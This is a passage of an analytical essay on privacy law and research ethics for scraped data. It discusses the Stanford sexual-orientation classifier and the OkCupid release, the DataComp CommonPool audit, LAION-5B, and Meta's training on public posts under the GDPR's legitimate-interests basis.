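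A more serious charge appeared in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Statistical Modeling. An anonymous psychologist reported that the published participant counts could not be reproduced from the posted data, and that the AUC fell below 57% once the rows were reshuffled. Gelman had not checked this. Leuner and Dawei Wang both found a signal in other photographs, so there is probably something to detect, though the true figures may be lower than 81%.

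Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, place the study in the tradition of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. They argue that the bad science causes the harm, because people who act on a wrong theory will hurt someone. Their argument is persuasive about the hormone theory, but the classifier would still threaten privacy if it relied only on glasses and lighting. Dawei Wang found that masking or blurring a photograph did not reliably hide its owner's sexual orientation, and concluded that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting privacy.

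### The case for using public data without review

A researcher who scrapes open dating profiles can avoid full review under the Common Rule for the same reasons as the narcolepsy lab. The researcher does not interact with the people in the profiles and probably does not collect private information. If a review board decided the information was private, the researcher could still rely on the exemption for publicly available information. The rule does not define "publicly available", but profiles on a site that anyone can join could reasonably count.

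There are also moral arguments for using public data without consent. Historians quote letters to newspapers without asking the writers, and nobody could collect consent from 70,000 people. Kosinski and Wang add that companies and governments already analyse faces, so the public deserved a warning. They say that their use of public pictures and standard tools gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy.

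Researchers seldom ask for approval to scrape. In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) searched conference papers on language processing and found that researchers had sought an ethics board's approval for fewer than 0.8% of those published since 2006. They looked closely at 58 papers that mentioned approval. Researchers had sought it for scraping in seven of these and for reusing an existing dataset in one.

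When an ethics board does review a study, it may be considering people other than those whose data the study uses. *At the Crossroads of Conspicuous and Concealable*, an earlier study of how people judge sexual orientation, had approval from the University of California, Los Angeles, and written consent from every participant. The participants were the people who judged the photographs. The paper lists the 300 photographs, which came from public dating profiles, as stimuli.

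### Replies to that case

The OkCupid data were not fully public. Zimmer (2016) noted in *OkCupid Study Reveals the Perils of Big-Data Science*, an essay for Wired, that users could restrict their profiles to people who had logged in. Zimmer concluded that the researchers had probably published some profiles that their owners meant to keep off the open web. The researchers, Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær (2016), answer in *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset* that they did no hacking, that anyone could have copied the data by hand, and that whether data are public depends on the definition. Copying by hand is possible in theory, but their table had room for about 179 million answers, and no visitor to the site could have compared users on that scale.

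Michael Zimmer, a scholar of internet research ethics, had addressed the same defence in "But the data is already public" (2010), which examined a dataset of Facebook profiles of an entire class of American college students. A review board had approved the project, and the researchers had removed the students' names and withheld the university's, but others identified it as Harvard from the description of the data. The research assistants belonged to the university's Facebook network, so they may have seen profiles that outsiders could not. Zimmer argued that people who share something with one audience have not agreed to its collection for another.

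This reply draws on the theory of contextual integrity, developed by Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology. It holds that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A description of a flow has to name the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. On OkCupid, a woman answers a question about sex for possible partners to read. They have profiles of their own, and she can delete her answer. The release left her words unchanged, but anyone could now read them and she could no longer take them back. The Stanford study changed the flow less, since it published averages and anonymised numbers, but it still used the pictures for a purpose that no dater would have had in mind.

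Nissenbaum treats such a breach as a warning, but accepts it if someone can show that the new flow of information serves important values better. This test is the theory's weak point as a rule for researchers, because people disagree about the norms of a dating site, and a scientist and a user may weigh the benefits differently.

In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016), Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford object that the American research rules, known as the Common Rule, treat public data as harmless because they assume that research harms people only when a scientist interacts with them or exposes private information. In data science, the harm often comes later, when someone combines datasets or infers a new fact. One of their examples is a study that used public information and geographic profiling to name the person behind the pseudonymous artist Banksy. They criticised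 a draft revision of the Common Rule for leaving most research on public datasets outside review, and the 2017 revision kept the exemption for public information.

Their diagnosis fits the Stanford study well, but ethics review would not have helped much there. A board had approved the study, and critics mainly feared harm to gay people who were not in the dataset, a long-range effect that boards do not weigh. A board could have helped most with the OkCupid release, because any competent member would have asked why the file needed usernames.

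Surveys suggest that users do not share the researchers' view of public data. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes (2018) surveyed 268 Twitter users. Most had not known that researchers used public tweets, and most thought researchers should need permission. In a British survey by Matthew Williams and colleagues (2017), about four in five Twitter users expected researchers to ask before publishing their tweets, and about nine in ten expected anonymity. People's answers also depended on who was doing the research and what it was about. Neither survey covered dating sites, and users' wish to be asked does not oblige researchers to ask. But the Common Rule's definition of private information depends on what people can reasonably expect, so evidence about their expectations should carry some weight.

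### The GDPR's answer

The American dispute is largely about whether the data are public. Most American state privacy laws exempt publicly available information, but under the GDPR a public profile is personal data like any other. The GDPR probably did not cover either project, since the Danish team collected its data before the regulation applied and the Stanford team studied Americans. A European university that repeated either project today would first need a legal basis.

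The EDPB's draft guidelines of April 2026 are fairly generous on the legal basis for research. A private body can often give research considerable weight when it balances its legitimate interests against people's rights, even if the research is commercial. It must also consider what those people reasonably expect, and the EDPB suggests consulting organisations that represent them. At Stanford, that would have meant consulting groups such as GLAAD before the study, rather than hearing from them afterwards.

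Article 9 is a bigger obstacle, since sexual orientation is special-category data. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has read the article broadly. In 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations of interests were published online, sometimes with a partner's name. It held that publishing a spouse's name was processing special-category data, because the name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that Article 9's ban on processing such data applies even if the information is incorrect and the controller was not looking for it. In 2024 it treated customers' orders from an online pharmacy as health data, although a customer might be buying for someone else.

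A classifier of sexual orientation therefore falls under Article 9 even when its predictions are wrong. Critics of the Court's approach object that almost any photograph could reveal something sensitive, such as a wheelchair or a headscarf, so the ban might cover nearly every collection of pictures. This is a problem for a company that gathers sensitive details by accident while training a model, but less so for a researcher who collects photographs to infer orientation.

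### When a person has "manifestly made public" sensitive data

The exception that seems most relevant to dating sites covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", and the Court interprets it narrowly. In the 2023 Meta case, it held that visiting a website, even one for gay dating, does not manifestly make data about the visit public. Information that someone shares by posting or clicking a button meets the exception only if the person has deliberately chosen, with full knowledge, to make it available to an unlimited number of people.

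A year later the Court decided a case that Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had brought against Meta. Schrems had mentioned that he was gay in a public panel discussion that was streamed online. The Court accepted that he might have made that fact public, but this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation, collected from outside apps and websites, to choose advertisements for him.

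The EDPB applies these rulings to research on social media. Under its guidelines, the narcolepsy lab would have to check the platform's settings and who posted the information. By that standard, a video blogger who talks about an illness has probably made it public, and political scientists may use opinions that politicians publish on open profiles. The guidelines are still a draft, but the main test comes from the Court.

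Under this test, the exception would clearly not cover OkCupid users who limited their profiles to people who had logged in. It is less certain whether it covers those who left their profiles open, because that depends on whether they chose the setting or the site applied it by default. Since a woman who states her religion has not thereby published her sexual habits, researchers would also have to judge each answer separately, which is hardly practical for 2,600 questions and 70,000 people.

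In a European version of the Stanford study, a man who writes on an open profile that he is looking for men may have made that fact public, so researchers could perhaps use it as a training label under the GDPR's exception for data people have manifestly made public. The exception would not cover applying the finished classifier to another man who has published a photograph but said nothing about his orientation.

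The remaining routes are explicit consent and a national research law. The EDPB lists section 10 of the Danish Data Protection Act among the laws meant to permit research with special-category data. The section covers studies of significant importance to society and prohibits later use of the data for other purposes. A Danish university might be able to study dating profiles under that section, but it could not put them online with usernames for anyone to download.

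## DataComp CommonPool: personal data in a web-scraped dataset

CommonPool, a research dataset from 2023, covers 12.8 billion captioned images from all over the web. The OkCupid team copied one website and knew what each column of its file held, but nobody has looked through more than a tiny part of CommonPool. Researchers who examined a thousandth of it in 2025 found passports, payment cards and hundreds of résumés. CommonPool's makers published a table of links and captions, not the images, which raises the question of whether such a table contains personal data.

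### From web pages to a table of links

CommonPool is the dataset from which entrants in DataComp, a machine-learning contest, try to pick the best training examples. Every entrant uses the same training program, which trains a CLIP model to match images with their captions. In most machine-learning contests, entrants instead get the same data and try to build the best model.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, describe building the pool from the web page archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, using its files from 2014 to November 2022. They extracted the addresses of images along with their alt-text, which serves as the caption. Alt-text is a short description that websites attach to an image for people who cannot see it.

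| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Extract image addresses with captions and drop repeated pairs | 88 billion |
| Try to download about 40 billion of the images | 16.8 billion |
| Drop offensive captions and sexually explicit images | 13.6 billion |
| Drop near-copies of the images used to test the models | 13.1 billion |
| Pick pairs at random | 12.8 billion |

No step searched for names, addresses or identity documents.

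The curators put the resulting table on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. Each row holds an image's address, its caption, its size, a numerical summary of its content, the position of any face, and a digital fingerprint that shows whether the image has changed. They also released random subsets, the smallest with 12.8 million rows. Users get the images by running a script that visits every address, so each user scrapes the web again.

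### Face blurring, opt-outs and a warning

The main privacy measure is face blurring. The curators ran a face detector called SCRFD on every image and recorded where it found faces, and the download script blurs those areas by default. In a test on 3,293 images, SCRFD found every clearly visible face in 90.5% of the images that contained any, compared with 93.8% for Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition.

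Blurring faces slightly lowered image-recognition accuracy in two small-scale comparisons by Gadre and colleagues, from 28.7% to 28.2% and from 20.9% to 19.6% on ImageNet, a standard test. They expect it to harm image generators more, because these have to draw faces. But users can switch the blurring off, and the recorded positions then show them exactly where the faces are. Blurring also leaves the captions unchanged, including any names.

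People can ask for removal through a form run by LAION, a German non-profit that released a similar dataset, LAION-5B, in 2022. Hugging Face also offers a search-and-removal tool from the company Spawning AI. Both routes depend on people suspecting that they are in the dataset. Website owners can refuse crawlers through a robots.txt file, which Common Crawl obeys, but many began refusing AI scrapers only in 2023, after the curators had finished collecting. The download script does not check robots.txt again, though it does obey refusals attached to individual images.

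The curators published a datasheet, a structured document describing how the dataset was made and what it contains. In it, they warn that it is "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". They also state that they notified nobody and held no formal ethics review. They followed the makers of LAION-5B, who had decided, much like the narcolepsy lab, that they needed no review because they did not interact with the people in the data and the data was public.

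The curators describe CommonPool as material for academic research and call building products on it "incredibly irresponsible", but their licence for the table allows commercial use.

### What the auditors found

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, downloaded the smallest version in April 2025 with the default settings. Of its 12.8 million links, 21.4% no longer worked, and 19% of those failed because the server refused access. The auditors used software to extract text from the images, then searched that text and the captions with keywords and with Presidio, a Microsoft program that flags likely names and identity numbers. Presidio often flags random digits as account numbers, so the auditors inspected the matches themselves before counting them.

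The researchers found payment cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, and US Social Security numbers. One image showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition. They also found another 142 entries that linked a full name to a religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, and the curators' face detector had missed 20 of them. Some images also contained metadata giving the exact location where they were taken.

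A keyword search for résumés returned 3,770 images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The auditors discarded any that were illegible or obviously fake, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a middle name, job title or university. That left 168 résumés. Some included home addresses, children's birth dates or a referee's phone number, and 20 had copies on several image-hosting sites. Job-seekers intend their résumés for employers, so including them in a web-scraped dataset fails the test of contextual integrity.

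Although the audit matched 168 people to their online profiles, the auditors' university decided that it was not human subjects research, because the data came from the web. The dataset's curators had relied on the same reasoning. The auditors took their own precautions, such as altering details in the examples they published. They also want ethics boards to re-examine scraped datasets that passed review earlier.

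### From the sample to 12.8 billion

Hong and colleagues counted 168 résumés in the sample, a random thousandth of CommonPool, so the best estimate for the whole dataset is 168,000. A count from a random sample typically varies by about its square root, which is 13 here, and an ordinary 95% interval extends about twice that on either side. Because they report several estimates and wanted 95% confidence in all of them together, they used a wider interval of about 2.5 times the square root, or 32. Scaled up, this gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000, and their headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end.

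To check SCRFD's face detection, the auditors ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images. Rekognition detected a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD detected none. The auditors looked at all 1,445 and found real human faces in 854; the rest were drawings or false alarms. That is 0.854% of the sample, which extrapolates to about 109 million images in the full dataset, with an interval of 100 to 119 million.

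These intervals account only for sampling error. The auditors searched mainly in English and left out résumés whose owners they could not find online, so the true number of résumés is probably higher. The face count leaves out faces that both detectors missed, and images in which SCRFD found some faces but not others. The curators' own test can be used to estimate how many images have missed faces. SCRFD reported faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, and the curators had found that about 76% of such reports were correct. If SCRFD finds every face in 90.5% of images with faces, it would miss at least one face in about 2,000 of the 100,000 images, or roughly 250 million images in the full dataset.

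The estimate of 109 million unblurred images may overstate the danger. Many links are dead, so if the 100,000 images all came from working links, a user in 2025 would have received about 86 million. Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels, the area of a 20-by-20 square, so few people could recognise them. Only 52 of the 854 images also contained a name, which scales up to nearly 7 million images. If the names belong to the people shown, that is probably a better measure of the danger than 100 million.

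By the time Hong and colleagues wrote, users had downloaded the DataComp tables 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. This total also covers the smaller versions and does not measure how many users then downloaded the images. It is not known whether any commercial model was trained on CommonPool, though some people who reported download problems said they worked for a company.

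### Whether links and captions are personal data

A résumé or a photograph of a recognisable face is clearly personal data under the GDPR, wherever it came from. Hong and colleagues conclude that the blurring did not make CommonPool anonymous, since it missed many faces and left names in captions. But their examples are mostly images, which the curators did not distribute.

LAION argues in *Questions, answered* that a name in the alt-text is not personal data if the picture does not show the person. This view is too narrow, because a caption that puts a named woman at a political rally reveals something about her even if the picture shows only the stage. However, a common name on its own might not identify anyone.

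A reader has to open a link to see what it leads to, but that step is hardly an obstacle under the GDPR's broad test of identifiability. In a related 2014 case about Google's search results, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine processes personal data when it indexes and links to other people's pages, and that its operator is a controller. The ruling applied the GDPR's predecessor, a directive with very similar definitions. The table is therefore probably personal data as long as the links work, and many captions remain personal data after the links break.

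Hong and colleagues define special-category data too broadly in two ways. They include children's data, which the GDPR protects separately but Article 9 does not list. They also treat every face image as biometric data, but under the GDPR a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can uniquely identify a person. Detecting a face in order to blur it is not such processing. Article 9 does apply to captions that state someone's religion or illness, and the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" will often not apply because someone else posted the picture.

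### Who is responsible along the chain

Several parties handle personal data between a website and a trained model, and more than one of them can be a controller. The table gives each party's most likely role where the GDPR applies.

| Stage | Who | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The site's operator | Controller for its own publication |
| Web archive | Common Crawl | Controller for the archive |
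| Table of links | DataComp's curators, through their institutions | Controllers, possibly joint, since they chose the purpose and the contents |
| Hosting | Hugging Face | Processor, meaning it handles data on a controller's behalf, if it only stores the table |
| Downloaded images | The university or company that runs the script | Controller for its own copy |
| Trained model | The developer | Controller for the training |

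Hong and colleagues mostly discuss the curators as an American team, but the datasheet also lists LAION, Graz University of Technology in Austria and the Jülich research centre in Germany. The GDPR applies directly to these institutions if they helped decide why and how the team built CommonPool.

It is harder to establish that the GDPR applies to an American company with no EU establishment. Hong and colleagues argue that scraping could count as monitoring people's behaviour in the EU. They cite Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs from social media for a face-search service. European authorities held that the GDPR applied to it. The argument is weaker for CommonPool, because Clearview's customers could look up a particular person, while a team that trains a general image model does not track anyone.

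As with Duke's images, the chain makes rights hard to exercise because nobody has a list of who holds copies. Hong and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus on the dataset, because correcting it would reach more people than correcting any single model.

### "Publicly available" information in American state law

Unlike the GDPR, American state privacy laws can exempt organizations below certain thresholds. California's act covers businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than $25 million. Oregon's law has no revenue threshold and also covers non-profits, but it generally applies only to organizations that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents. The university teams behind CommonPool probably fall outside California's act, and Oregon's law took effect a year after the dataset's release. A large technology company that trains on the dataset would probably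 fall under both laws.

Both laws exclude "publicly available" information from their definitions of personal data. The exclusion covers government records, material from widely distributed media, and information that a business reasonably believes a person lawfully made public. California does not extend it to information that someone shared with a restricted audience, or to biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge.

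Hong and colleagues argue that CommonPool cannot meet this standard. A business needs a reasonable basis for its belief, and one that scrapes automatically has none, because it does not know who posted an image or for whom. One of the most frequent sources in the sample, a website that accounts for about 0.4% of CommonPool, now shows visitors a login page. Nobody can tell whether the page was there when Common Crawl visited.

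A company could reply that an open page with no login is a reasonable basis, and that much of the dataset comes from news sites. Hong and colleagues seem to recognise the strength of this reply, because they propose a new definition that would exclude scraped data unless the business can show that the person knowingly allowed unrestricted reuse. They would hardly need it if the present wording already excluded such data. Their claim that Oregon requires consent for all children's data, whatever the source, is also doubtful. Sensitive data are a kind of personal data, so publicly available information, which falls outside the definition of personal data, would escape the consent rule too.

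### Telling people whose data came from elsewhere

The duty to inform people afterwards, which the narcolepsy lab faced, comes from Article 14 of the GDPR. The controller must tell them, normally within a month, who it is, why and on what legal basis it is using the data, where the data came from, and what rights they have. There is an exception where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, which applies particularly to research with suitable safeguards. Under Recital 62, the factors to consider include the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards.

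The exception to the notice requirement seems to apply to most people in CommonPool. A photograph of a stranger in a street comes with no address, so a controller could find the person only through face recognition, which would intrude on them more than the missing notice does. Under Article 11, a controller need not collect extra information about people merely to comply with the regulation.

Résumés, by contrast, usually give an email address or phone number, but they are hard to find. The auditors checked 3,634 images to find 168 people, so a search of the whole dataset would require checking about 3.6 million images. At half a minute each, this would take 30,000 hours, which a regulator would probably accept as disproportionate for a research project.

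The rule against holding unnecessary data still applies to the résumés, and deleting them takes far less work than notifying the people they describe. Dropping every image that matched the auditors' keywords would have removed about 0.03% of the pool. This would have required running text-recognition software on billions of images, but the curators were already running several other programs on each one.

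A controller that relies on the exception must still protect people's interests, which includes making the information public. LAION has published such a notice online. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains on a public page that its training material incidentally contains names, contact details and biographical information, and that people may object or ask for erasure. CommonPool's datasheet gives the dataset's purpose and source and a contact address, but no legal basis under the GDPR. The datasheet is in the appendix of a machine-learning paper, where few people would look for a privacy notice.

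An opinion piece from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that the EDPB and the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, expect developers of language models to let people object in advance by keeping lists of websites that people do not want scraped for personal data. It argues that this goes beyond the GDPR, which gives people a right to object only on grounds relating to their particular situation. Such a list would not affect material that Common Crawl had already stored.

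### LAION-5B and the defence that it holds only links

LAION-5B contained about 5.85 billion links and captions, also from Common Crawl. The developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen trained them on parts of it. LAION maintains that it stores no images, so it has none to remove. In 2022, an artist known as Lapine found that the dataset linked to a photograph of her face that a doctor had taken for her medical records in 2013. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the image was responsible. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* adds that LAION processed removal requests only if the image was linked to identifying details such as a name or address, so she probably had little chance of getting the link removed.

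In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 working links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day. LAION (2023) repeated that it offered only links but, after talking to Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, added that the GDPR required the immediate deletion of such data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a list of links falls outside the regulation.

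The dataset returned in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) had compared its records with lists of known abuse images from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead. It also removed links to children's photographs that Human Rights Watch (2024) had reported. Human Rights Watch welcomed this but said it had examined fewer than 6,000 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. Users must now share their contact details to download the new version, but Hugging Face still lists 4,269 downloads in a month for one part of it. Owners of old copies can compare them with the new release and delete any records it leaves out, but nobody can make them do so, and LAION accepts that it has no control over copies already in circulation.

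### The case for open datasets

Gadre and colleagues argue that researchers cannot study training data that has not been released. OpenAI trained its original CLIP model on 400 million image-text pairs and never released them, so outsiders could not tell how much of the model's success came from the data. Using CommonPool, the curators showed that selecting the data carefully improves a model. A model trained on the best 1.4 billion pairs reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 72.3% for one trained on the whole pool and 75.5% for OpenAI's model, which used the same amount of computing. CommonPool's smaller versions also let teams with little money take part in the research.

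The GDPR prohibits holding more personal data than necessary, and how much is necessary depends on the purpose. A developer who only wants a good model does not need all 12.8 billion pairs, and gets a better model by discarding most of them. A researcher comparing filtering methods does need a large unfiltered pool, but not one that contains identity documents.

LAION also argues that openness is safer because outsiders can find faults. There is good evidence for this, since Thiel could search LAION-5B and Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only because anyone could download the datasets. Companies that scrape the web privately probably hold similar material, but outsiders cannot check. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs may make companies more secretive.

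However, outsiders could also inspect a dataset under controlled access. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes Thiel as saying that a scrape of the whole internet should have stayed within a research project, if anyone made one at all, and should not have become open without much more careful checking. Re-LAION-5B's access conditions are a modest step in that direction. Limiting CommonPool's licence to research would at least have matched what the curators wrote in the datasheet, although Duke's dataset showed that such terms are hard to enforce after release.

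## Meta's training on public posts: the legitimate-interests basis

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could write to every account holder, unlike CommonPool's curators, who did not know who most of the people in their images were. When Meta decided to train its AI models on the public posts of European adults, it wrote to them and offered a form for objecting. It did not ask for their consent, relying instead on legitimate interests as its legal basis. Many companies train models on the same basis, so the dispute over Meta's plan has become the main European test of it.

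### The plan, the pause and the restart

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's data-protection authority, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), that it wanted to train its large language model, a system that learns to generate text, on content that adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram (*DPC statement on Meta AI*, 2025). The DPC takes the lead on Meta in the EU because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland.

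Users had until 26 June 2024 to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*. On 6 June noyb, the campaign group that Maximilian Schrems founded, announced complaints in 11 EU countries. According to *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a German law professor's critical account of the affair, noyb mainly objected that the new privacy policy seemed to cover non-public data and that users had no effective way to get their data out again. Meta answered that it would use only public content and would leave out minors' accounts. The DPC had also raised concerns, and on 14 June it welcomed Meta's decision to pause its plans.

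In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, because the national authorities had no common position. The DPC asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, how a controller can justify relying on legitimate interests to develop a model and then to use it, and what happens if the training was unlawful. The board answered on 17 December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Opinion gives authorities criteria for judging individual cases but does not assess Meta or any other company.

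Meta then revised its documents and announced in April 2025 that training would start on 27 May. It planned to use public posts, photographs, captions and comments, along with what users typed into its AI features. The DPC made recommendations and on 21 May listed Meta's responses. Meta had notified all users in both years, lengthened the notice period, simplified the objection form and kept it open for over a year. It had also added filters on the training data and the model's output, added steps to remove identifying details, and updated its risk assessments. The DPC demanded a report on how well these measures worked, due in October 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that the authorities in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg had meanwhile warned users to object if they did not want Meta to use their posts.

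The list from the Data Protection Commission (DPC) was not a formal approval, and the DPC can still investigate a company that followed its advice. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this kind of supervision as voluntary engagement before a product launches, separate from the DPC's formal inquiries.

### The Cologne ruling and later proceedings

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May 2025 for an order to stop the training. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the order the next day. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the judges held that Meta had a legitimate purpose and no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it. They had no doubt that training needs large amounts of data, and thought that nobody could reliably anonymise all of it. They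 also found that Meta's interests outweighed those of users, who had known about the plan since the previous year and could object. The judgment is final in the urgent proceedings, which involved only a brief review, and the parties can still bring full proceedings.

The Cologne court's reasoning on sensitive data is the most doubtful part of its decision. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the court allowed Meta to train on sensitive data, including health data, that users had shared publicly. The court reasoned that people who post about their own illness on a public profile have manifestly made it public. For sensitive facts about other people, it held that the Article 9 ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal, an approach the Court of Justice had developed for search engines. That approach is hard to reconcile with a later Court of Justice ruling, which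 the EDPB quotes in its Opinion. Under that ruling, a company that collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items may not process any of the set if it contains even one sensitive item that no exception covers. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data-protection commissioner, called the Cologne decision "unbelievable".

Pesch also criticises the procedure. The judges relied on informal statements from a Meta product director in California and on a DPC press release that had appeared the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the consumer organisation's side, told Pesch that the judges had leaned against Meta during the six hours of argument. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told the court that he had serious concerns and would start his own urgent proceedings, but after the ruling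 he dropped them in favour of a common European approach. He considered it legally possible to use posts from after mid-2024, when Meta had announced its plans, so his doubts seem to have been mostly about older posts.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) finds the judgment convincing and consistent with the assessments of the DPC and the EDPB. This is fair for the DPC, but the EDPB had said only that legitimate interests might be suitable, depending on facts that the court could barely test in an urgent hearing.

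Meta started training on 27 May 2025, the day the court published its reasons. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training. In August that court dismissed the application as not urgent, without deciding whether the training complied with the GDPR. Other companies have made similar plans. *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) describes how LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission of its plans in March 2025, received recommendations, and aimed to begin in November.

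The main complaint is still open. In a 1 November Digi.no article, *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026), Tobias Judin of the Norwegian data-protection authority said that the Irish case against Meta was continuing. Newman's *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* (2026) reports that an Irish commissioner said in April that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can review whether AI companies balance interests correctly.

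Two disputes in late 2026 concern other kinds of data. In October, Meta changed its terms for business accounts so that it could use content from websites connected to those accounts. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes how Meta postponed the change after protests and deleted the word "train", but kept broad permission to develop its advertising and business products. Norwegian news publishers won a district court order that stops Meta from applying the terms until there is a final ruling on whether they are lawful. The GDPR gives a newspaper no rights over its articles, though it protects the people named in them.

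The second dispute is closer to the 2024 complaints. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, says that several unnamed companies had planned to train models on private messages. Their AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, would have extracted the messages from email and chat accounts. The companies have now promised not to do this. The DPC considers such training incompatible with the GDPR, partly because the other people in a conversation are unlikely to know about the agent. It has been much more lenient about training on public posts.

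### Interest, necessity and balance on Meta's facts

A controller that relies on legitimate interests must pass all three steps of the test, and the EDPB expects it to write down its reasoning before it starts processing the data.

The interest must be lawful, real and clearly stated. The EDPB gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example, so Meta's aim qualifies even though Meta hopes to profit from it. Critics have a stronger argument that Meta did not state its interest clearly. Pesch notes that Meta referred at different times to its Llama models, to the assistant built on them and to "AI models" in general. An authority can hardly tell how much data a vaguely stated interest requires or what risks it creates.

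Processing is necessary if it would achieve the aim and no less intrusive method would do so equally well. The amount of data also matters. The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if a model trained without them would serve the purpose. Meta had released several generations of Llama before it began training on Europeans' public posts, so it could build a chatbot without those posts. But it said it wanted models that reflect Europe's languages, cultures and history, which requires text from Europeans.

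It is less obvious that Meta needed public posts from every adult who did not object. It could have used a sample or only the posts of people who agreed. Meta could reply that volunteers are unlikely to be typical and that having less data would most affect languages with few speakers. The Cologne court accepted the general point that training needs a great deal of data, but a fuller hearing could examine how much the last hundred million posts improve the model.

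The third step weighs Meta's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Under the EDPB's criteria, the outcome depends on the kind of data, the scale, the possible consequences and what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posted holiday photographs in 2012 could not have expected a company to train a chatbot on them. The posts' public visibility, users' direct relationship with Meta and the notices all help the company, but the EDPB warns that people do not necessarily expect something because a privacy policy mentions it. Judin's rule of thumb is that training on personal data requires consent, while an opt-out may be enough for less sensitive data or particularly weighty purposes. In its 2023 Meta case about personalised advertising, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing and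 that users did not expect it.

If the balancing test seems to go against a company, extra safeguards can change the result. The EDPB does not count measures that the law already requires, so Meta should get little credit for its impact assessment or a basic privacy notice. Filters that go beyond the GDPR's requirements can count, as can a delay between collecting data and using them, which gives people time to exercise their rights.

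Meta's objection form offers more than the law requires. Under Article 21, people need a reason relating to their particular situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue. Meta says it accepts every objection, with or without a reason. The EDPB lists this kind of unconditional opt-out as a useful safeguard.

Meta's objection form applies only to future training, as Pesch points out, and covers only what the objector posts. Suppose Anna publishes a photograph of eight guests at her wedding. Even if all eight have objected, Meta can still train on the photograph unless Anna objects too. The same applies to a guest who has never had a Facebook account and so never received a notice. Judin concludes that people can hardly ever be sure that Meta is not using their data, even if they delete their accounts. Private messages have a similar gap, because Meta says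 that it does not train on them unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI.

Meta's case is therefore strongest for posts that informed adults wrote about themselves after mid-2024. It is weaker for older posts, and weakest for people who appear in someone else's posts, because they received no warning and had no objection form that worked for them.

The legitimate-interests test does not settle two other questions. People gave Meta their posts to use a social network, so training is further processing, and Meta had to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 9 also applies separately to sensitive data, regardless of the result of the balancing test. The EDPB did not analyse either question in its Opinion.

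### The same test for a university lab

A lab at a private university can rely on legitimate interests, unlike the narcolepsy lab, which belonged to a public university. Such a lab might want to copy two million public Facebook posts in Low German, a regional language of northern Germany, and train a small language model on them for research.

| | Meta | The lab |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Developing and selling AI products | Research on a language with little written material |
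| Necessity | Disputed, given the volume | Easier to show, if names and usernames are removed |
| Link to the people | Direct, through their accounts | None |
| Notice | In the app | Public notice, or individual messages if feasible |
| Objection | Form linked to the account | The lab must build its own opt-out list |
| Access to the model | Anyone could download Llama | The lab can keep it in-house |

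The lab has a stronger case than Meta on necessity and scale. Most of the Low German that people write today may well be on social media, and the lab does not need to know who wrote what. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones when identity does not matter, as in training language models. The lab's research purpose also counts in its favour under the EDPB's draft research guidelines.

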